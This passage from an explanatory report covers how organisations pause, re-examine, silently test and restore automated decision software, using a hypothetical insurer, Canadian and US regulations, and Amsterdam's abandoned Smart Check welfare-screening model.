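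Because surgeons and radiotherapists rely on these outlines, the researchers used only two decisions, approve and reject, and rejected any model that scored below the last approved one. They approved the round 7 model, which scored 0.742. After they began adding scans from before surgery, they rejected the next five models, which scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698 on the same test patients.

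A rule with no tolerance can reject a good model by chance. Scores varied so much between patients that the average over the 200 test cases has a standard error of about 0.022, which is larger than the fall of 0.019 between rounds 7 and 8. The comparison between rounds is more precise than this standard error implies, because every model outlined the same 200 tumours, but the fall is still weak evidence that the model got worse.

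Some tolerance therefore seems reasonable, but Afdideh and colleagues found that all five models would have passed with a margin of 0.019, because each model that passed became the standard for the next. After a model passed with a score of 0.723, for example, the next needed only 0.704. The last of the five would have passed with a score 0.044 below the best model's. The FDA advises comparing each version with the original, and applying the same margin to the original reference as well would have blocked any model that scored below 0.707.

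## What must be re-examined before automation resumes?

A repaired model can pass its test and still be unfit to decide cases, because the test covers only what someone thought to measure. Before the hypothetical insurer lets its software refuse claims again, it needs to know why the results got worse and whether what its decisions depend on is still sound.

### Why a recovered error rate is not enough

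The new broker's date problem would seem to disappear every month. The broker sends each claim on the day of treatment, so the software misreads dates only in the first 12 days of a month. An insurer that watched only the error rate would restore automation in late August, and the mistakes would return on 1 September.

An apparent recovery can also be due to chance. The insurer's chart for refusals triggers an alarm when auditors find 11 or more wrong refusals in a weekly sample of 200. If the share of refusals that are wrong stays at 5%, auditors will find an average of 10 a week, and in the week after an alarm they will find 10 or fewer about 58% of the time.

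Adding human review can hide the software's faults. If the software recommends 12 wrong refusals a day and reviewers catch 8, only the usual 4 go out, so an audit of the letters would suggest that the software had fully recovered. Auditors therefore have to score the software's recommendations rather than the letters sent. If autonomy was reduced because the law changed, the error rate may never have changed.

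### Legal basis and inputs

The legal basis should be re-examined first, since there is no point in testing a decision that the software may not lawfully make. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. Its 2023 version required them to consult their lawyers from the start of a project and to check on a schedule that each system complied with the legislation behind its programme. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments must still consult lawyers, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026.

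Departments must also complete an impact assessment, then review and reapprove it when a system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of changes that call for a new assessment, such as using the system for a different service or group of clients. Retraining that leaves the system working much as before does not require one. All the examples are changes to the system or its use, so if the law changes but the software doesn't, a department has to rely on the scheduled compliance check.

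The guide also excludes software that only applies criteria fixed by law and does not replace anyone's judgment. An amendment like Australia's change from "must" to "may" could therefore bring unaltered software under the Canadian rules, because the software would now be replacing an official's judgment.

A new assessment can change how much autonomy a system may have. The questionnaire allots up to 169 points for risk, and a score of 51% or more puts a system at Level III or above, where the 2023 rules required a person to make the final decision. The current rules still tie human involvement to the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for safeguards deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with 95 risk points (56%) would drop to about 81 (48%), which is Level II, where the 2023 rules let software decide alone. A department that adds safeguards after a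 fault could thus gain permission for more automation than it had before, so it should test the safeguards before claiming the points.

A repair that adds inputs can bring an automated system under new rules. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), in force in its present form since 15 October 2025, requires life, car and health insurers to make sure that the external consumer data they use are credible, relevant and appropriate for their purpose. These data include credit scores, purchasing habits and court records, but for health insurers they exclude medical records. A health insurer whose software uses only invoices and medical files may therefore only have to declare each year that it uses no external consumer data. If programmers then give the software each customer's credit score to reduce wrong refusals, the repaired version will come under rules that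 did not apply to the old one.

### Cut-offs and effects on different groups

The insurer needs to choose the cut-off again, based on current claims and the reviewers it has available. The London breast-screening trial showed that a sound model with an outdated cut-off can perform badly. A retrained model may also give different scores to the same claims. If the old cut-off sent staff 100 doubtful claims a day and now sends them 160, they have six more hours of work each day. Colorado's regulation does not mention cut-offs, but it does require insurers that use external data to monitor their models' performance and account for drift.

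The repair may also have left the fault in place for one group. Suppose auditors find that 16 of 800 sampled refusals were wrong, which is the normal 2%. If 80 of those refusals were for claims in Spanish, and 8 of the 80 were wrong, the error rate was 10% for the Spanish-language refusals and 1.1% for the rest.

Canadian departments must use Gender-based Analysis Plus to look for such differences when they develop or modify a system. The 2026 guidance on impact assessments confirms that this duty still applies. American rules currently require less. Colorado's regulation requires insurers to describe their tests for racial discrimination, but the state has not yet specified the tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that insurers may leave the description out of their annual reports until the state does so.

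American lenders also now have less legal reason to compare groups. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that this federal fair-lending regulation dropped the "effects test" on 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral rule could be unlawful because it hurt one group more than another. An organisation can still make the comparison with little extra work, since its auditors have already found the errors and only need to count them by group.

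### The reasons for a refusal and the fallback

Regulation B also requires lenders to tell people why they were refused. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately explain the refusal. The CFPB has since archived that circular, and in May 2025 it withdrew a related one on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The duty to give reasons still stands, because the circulars only interpreted the regulation and the 2026 amendments changed three other parts of it.

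A refusal letter can describe the software's reasoning accurately even when that reasoning rests on a wrong fact. The software misread the broker's September claim and refused it because the treatment seemed to have taken place before the cover began. Including the dates in the letter (treatment on 9 April, cover from 1 July) would have let the customer spot the mistake in seconds. Colorado's regulation similarly requires insurers that use external data to give people the information they need to take "meaningful action" after an adverse decision.

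The fallback is the part least covered by the rules. The 2023 version of Canada's directive required departments to have continuity plans in case a higher-impact system became unavailable. Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft amendments, omits this clause and reuses its number, 6.3.8, for the duty to analyse effects on different groups. Even the old clause covered only systems that were unavailable, not ones that were running and making mistakes. Under Canada's guideline for banks and insurers, these institutions will be expected to have contingency plans for a model that deteriorates, but only from May 2027.

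The insurer's reviewers are well practised when a period of reduced automation ends, but may be out of practice six months later. So before moving them to other work, the insurer should record who would take over refusals next time and schedule their first practice day.

### Running the software silently

During a silent run, reviewers must not know what the software would have decided. If the insurer sends them only the 200 claims a day that the software would refuse, they know what it recommended for each one. The insurer can mix in 50 claims a day that the software would pay, without marking which are which. This increases the reviewers' work from 20 hours a day to 25.

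When a reviewer and the software disagree, an auditor settles the case, because the reviewer may be wrong. The auditor should also read some cases on which the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

According to the Canadian guide, the directive doesn't apply to tests whose results play no part in decisions about real clients, but it does apply to a live pilot, even one that affects only a few people. A department can therefore start a silent run before finishing its new impact assessment. But it has to keep the output hidden, because showing an officer a score during a real decision counts as partial automation.

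While automation is reduced, reviewers see an unrepresentative sample of claims. If 12 of the 200 recommended refusals are wrong, the other 188 (94%) should be refused, compared with about 10% of all claims. Retraining the software on these cases alone would teach it that nearly every claim should be refused.

The mixed pile distorts measurements too. Suppose the software is wrong on 6% of refusals and 2% of payments. The 250 files will contain about 13 errors, or 5.2%. But refusals are only a tenth of the normal caseload, so the insurer has to weight the two rates accordingly:

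$$0.1 \times 6\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 2.4\%$$

### A stricter test for restarting

If the insurer used one threshold for both decisions, it would take refusals away from the software after any week with 11 or more errors in the sample of 200, and give them back after any week with 10 or fewer. A partly successful repair that left 5% of refusals wrong would produce an average of 10 errors a week, so the software would lose or regain its authority about 25 times a year. Managers could not plan the reviewers' work, and whether a person read a customer's file would depend on chance in the previous week's audit.

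The insurer can prevent this by requiring a lower error rate to restart automation than the rate that stops it. Automation stops at 11 errors in 200, or 5.5%. To restart it, the insurer could require four weeks of silent running with no more than 20 errors in 800, or 2.5%.

| Refusals that are really wrong | Errors expected in 800 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 87% |
| 3% | 24 | 24% |
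| 4% | 32 | 2% |
| 5% | 40 | less than 0.1% |

A properly repaired system will usually pass the first time, and the half-repaired one will almost never pass. Software that gets 3% of refusals wrong is the difficult case, because it has about one chance in four of passing and, once back in use, would take around 23 weeks on average to set off the alarm. Requiring eight weeks with no more than 40 errors would cut its chance of passing to about 14%, but would add another month of full review. After a failed attempt, staff should find a cause before they try again, because otherwise weak software will eventually pass by luck.

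The insurer can then return cases to automation one type at a time. Refusals of duplicate invoices are a sensible start, because a clerk can check them quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse. Refusals for lapsed policies could follow a month later. Refusals on medical grounds stay with clinicians wherever the law requires it. Australia's employment department also restarted in stages. For a rare type of case, the rule of three is a better guide to how many correct decisions are enough than a monthly total. A hospital may have to wait longer than the insurer if the manufacturer's change control plan does not cover the repair.

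At each stage of restoring automated refusals, the insurer should keep sending a random tenth of them to people who cannot see the software's answer. These reviews are its only measure of how people would have decided the same claims.

### Correcting past decisions

Restoring the software does not correct the refusals it has already issued, so these need a look-back review. The review begins by dating the fault, which started before the alarm. If the cause was a legal change, the fault dates from the day the new provision took effect. If it was an update or a new layout, the date is usually in the logs. If nobody knows the cause, the insurer can estimate that the fault began the week after its running total was last at zero. In the nine-week run used earlier to explain the chart, the total was last at zero in week 4 and the alarm came in week 9, so the best estimate is week 5. This estimate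 can be wrong by several weeks, so staff should also read a sample of older refusals and move the date back if they find the same mistake.

About 5,000 of the 50,000 decisions in those five weeks were refusals. Reading every refusal would take staff 500 hours. It is quicker to run the refusals through the repaired software and have staff read only those whose result changes. If 300 change, that would take 30 hours. The repaired software may repeat some of the old errors, so staff should also read a random sample of the other 4,700. The review should also include claims that the software paid only in part.

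If the law required a person to decide and none did, rerunning the software does not correct the error. The error affects every refusal in the period, including those that a person would have made anyway.

The insurer then has to choose between judging each affected claim and paying all of them. Let $r$ be the share of affected refusals that were right after all, $v$ the average amount of a claim, and $c$ the cost of reviewing one. Paying everyone is cheaper when

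$$r v < c$$

If a fifth of the refusals were right and a review costs $4 (six minutes at $40 an hour), paying the refused claims in bulk is cheaper than reviewing each one when the claims are below $20. If staff have to request records from the clinic and a review costs $60, that threshold rises to $300.

This counts only the insurer's money. Bulk payment also reaches people who would never answer a letter, like most of the job seekers whom the Australian department asked for more information. Individual review makes more sense when the sums are large or the answer depends on someone's circumstances. In that case the insurer should start from its own files and write to the person first, giving the date of the refusal and the amount at stake. If the fault led to overpayments, a person should decide whether to ask for any money back, because automatic demands would be new automated decisions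 based on data the insurer already knows to be unreliable.

### Records for the regulator

In Colorado, insurers that use external data must keep an up-to-date, version-controlled inventory of their models and explain every material change. A company officer must sign the annual report, and an insurer that cannot attest to compliance must submit a corrective action plan. Health insurers have had to be able to produce this documentation since 1 July 2026.

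To judge a particular pull-back and restart, a regulator would need more:

- the written trigger, the measurement or event that set it off, and the time;
- the name of whoever ordered the pull-back, and the cases it covered;
- for each decision, the software version, the values it read from the documents, the score, the cut-off and the reason given to the customer;
- the reviewers' own decisions, marked to show which they made before seeing the recommendation;
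- the cause of the fault and the evidence for it;
- the legal advice, and the results of the checks on inputs, cut-offs, groups, reasons and fallback;
- the restart test as the insurer wrote it down beforehand, with every attempt, including the failures;
- the dates the look-back review covered, the people it found, and what the insurer paid them.

The values that the software read are easy to overlook when keeping records. An insurer that keeps only the scanned invoice and the final refusal cannot show that the software misread 4 September as 9 April. It also needs the old version of the software to reproduce the error. The 2023 version of Canada's directive required departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of proprietary systems. The 2024 draft would also have required them to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which people overrode the software.

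### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check system scored welfare applications and flagged some for further investigation. The city tested it without consequences for applicants, repaired it, tried it on live cases and then abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an eight-month analysis by investigative journalists. The city gave them the model and ran their tests on its own data.

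The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. These did not include gender or ethnic background, though the model's designers knew that some of them could act as substitutes for those traits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The software did not reject anyone by itself. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, have a larger share of them end in rejection, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers.

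The designers trained the model on past investigations, so they had the same problem as an insurer that learns from its reviewers' files. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

For the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

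| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. By the measure in the last row, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken.

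To repair the model, the city changed how much weight each training case carried. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

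The repaired model then screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The City of Amsterdam had said in its public register of algorithms that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one found something barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

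Lighthouse Reports thinks part of the failure was easy to fix. The model flagged too many people, which suggests the cut-off was too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports gives the gaps without margins of error, so chance may account for some of the change. Its account also mentions no second silent run, so the city may have first run the repaired model on new applications when the results already counted.

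Nobody can say whether the model did worse than caseworkers would have done that summer, because it had fully replaced their screening. The caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men in the earlier comparison. If the city had left a random tenth of applications to them during the pilot, it could have compared their results with the model's.

People also disagree about whether any such system could be fair. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carried the project's reporting, treats this as an open question. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, although models that make mistakes generally cannot equalise every measure at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates this conflict when it argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another if groups differ in the share of cases that deserve investigation. The figures in the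 table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had something to investigate. A model that made no mistakes would flag exactly those people, which would shrink the gap in the first row from 18 points to 13 and eliminate the gaps in the other three rows.

Smart Check is therefore evidence that a repair can look successful on old applications and fail on new ones. It is weaker evidence that fair screening is impossible, because its designers worked with subjective labels and an unrepresentative set of past cases. The results on old applications were also uncertain. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the repaired model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.
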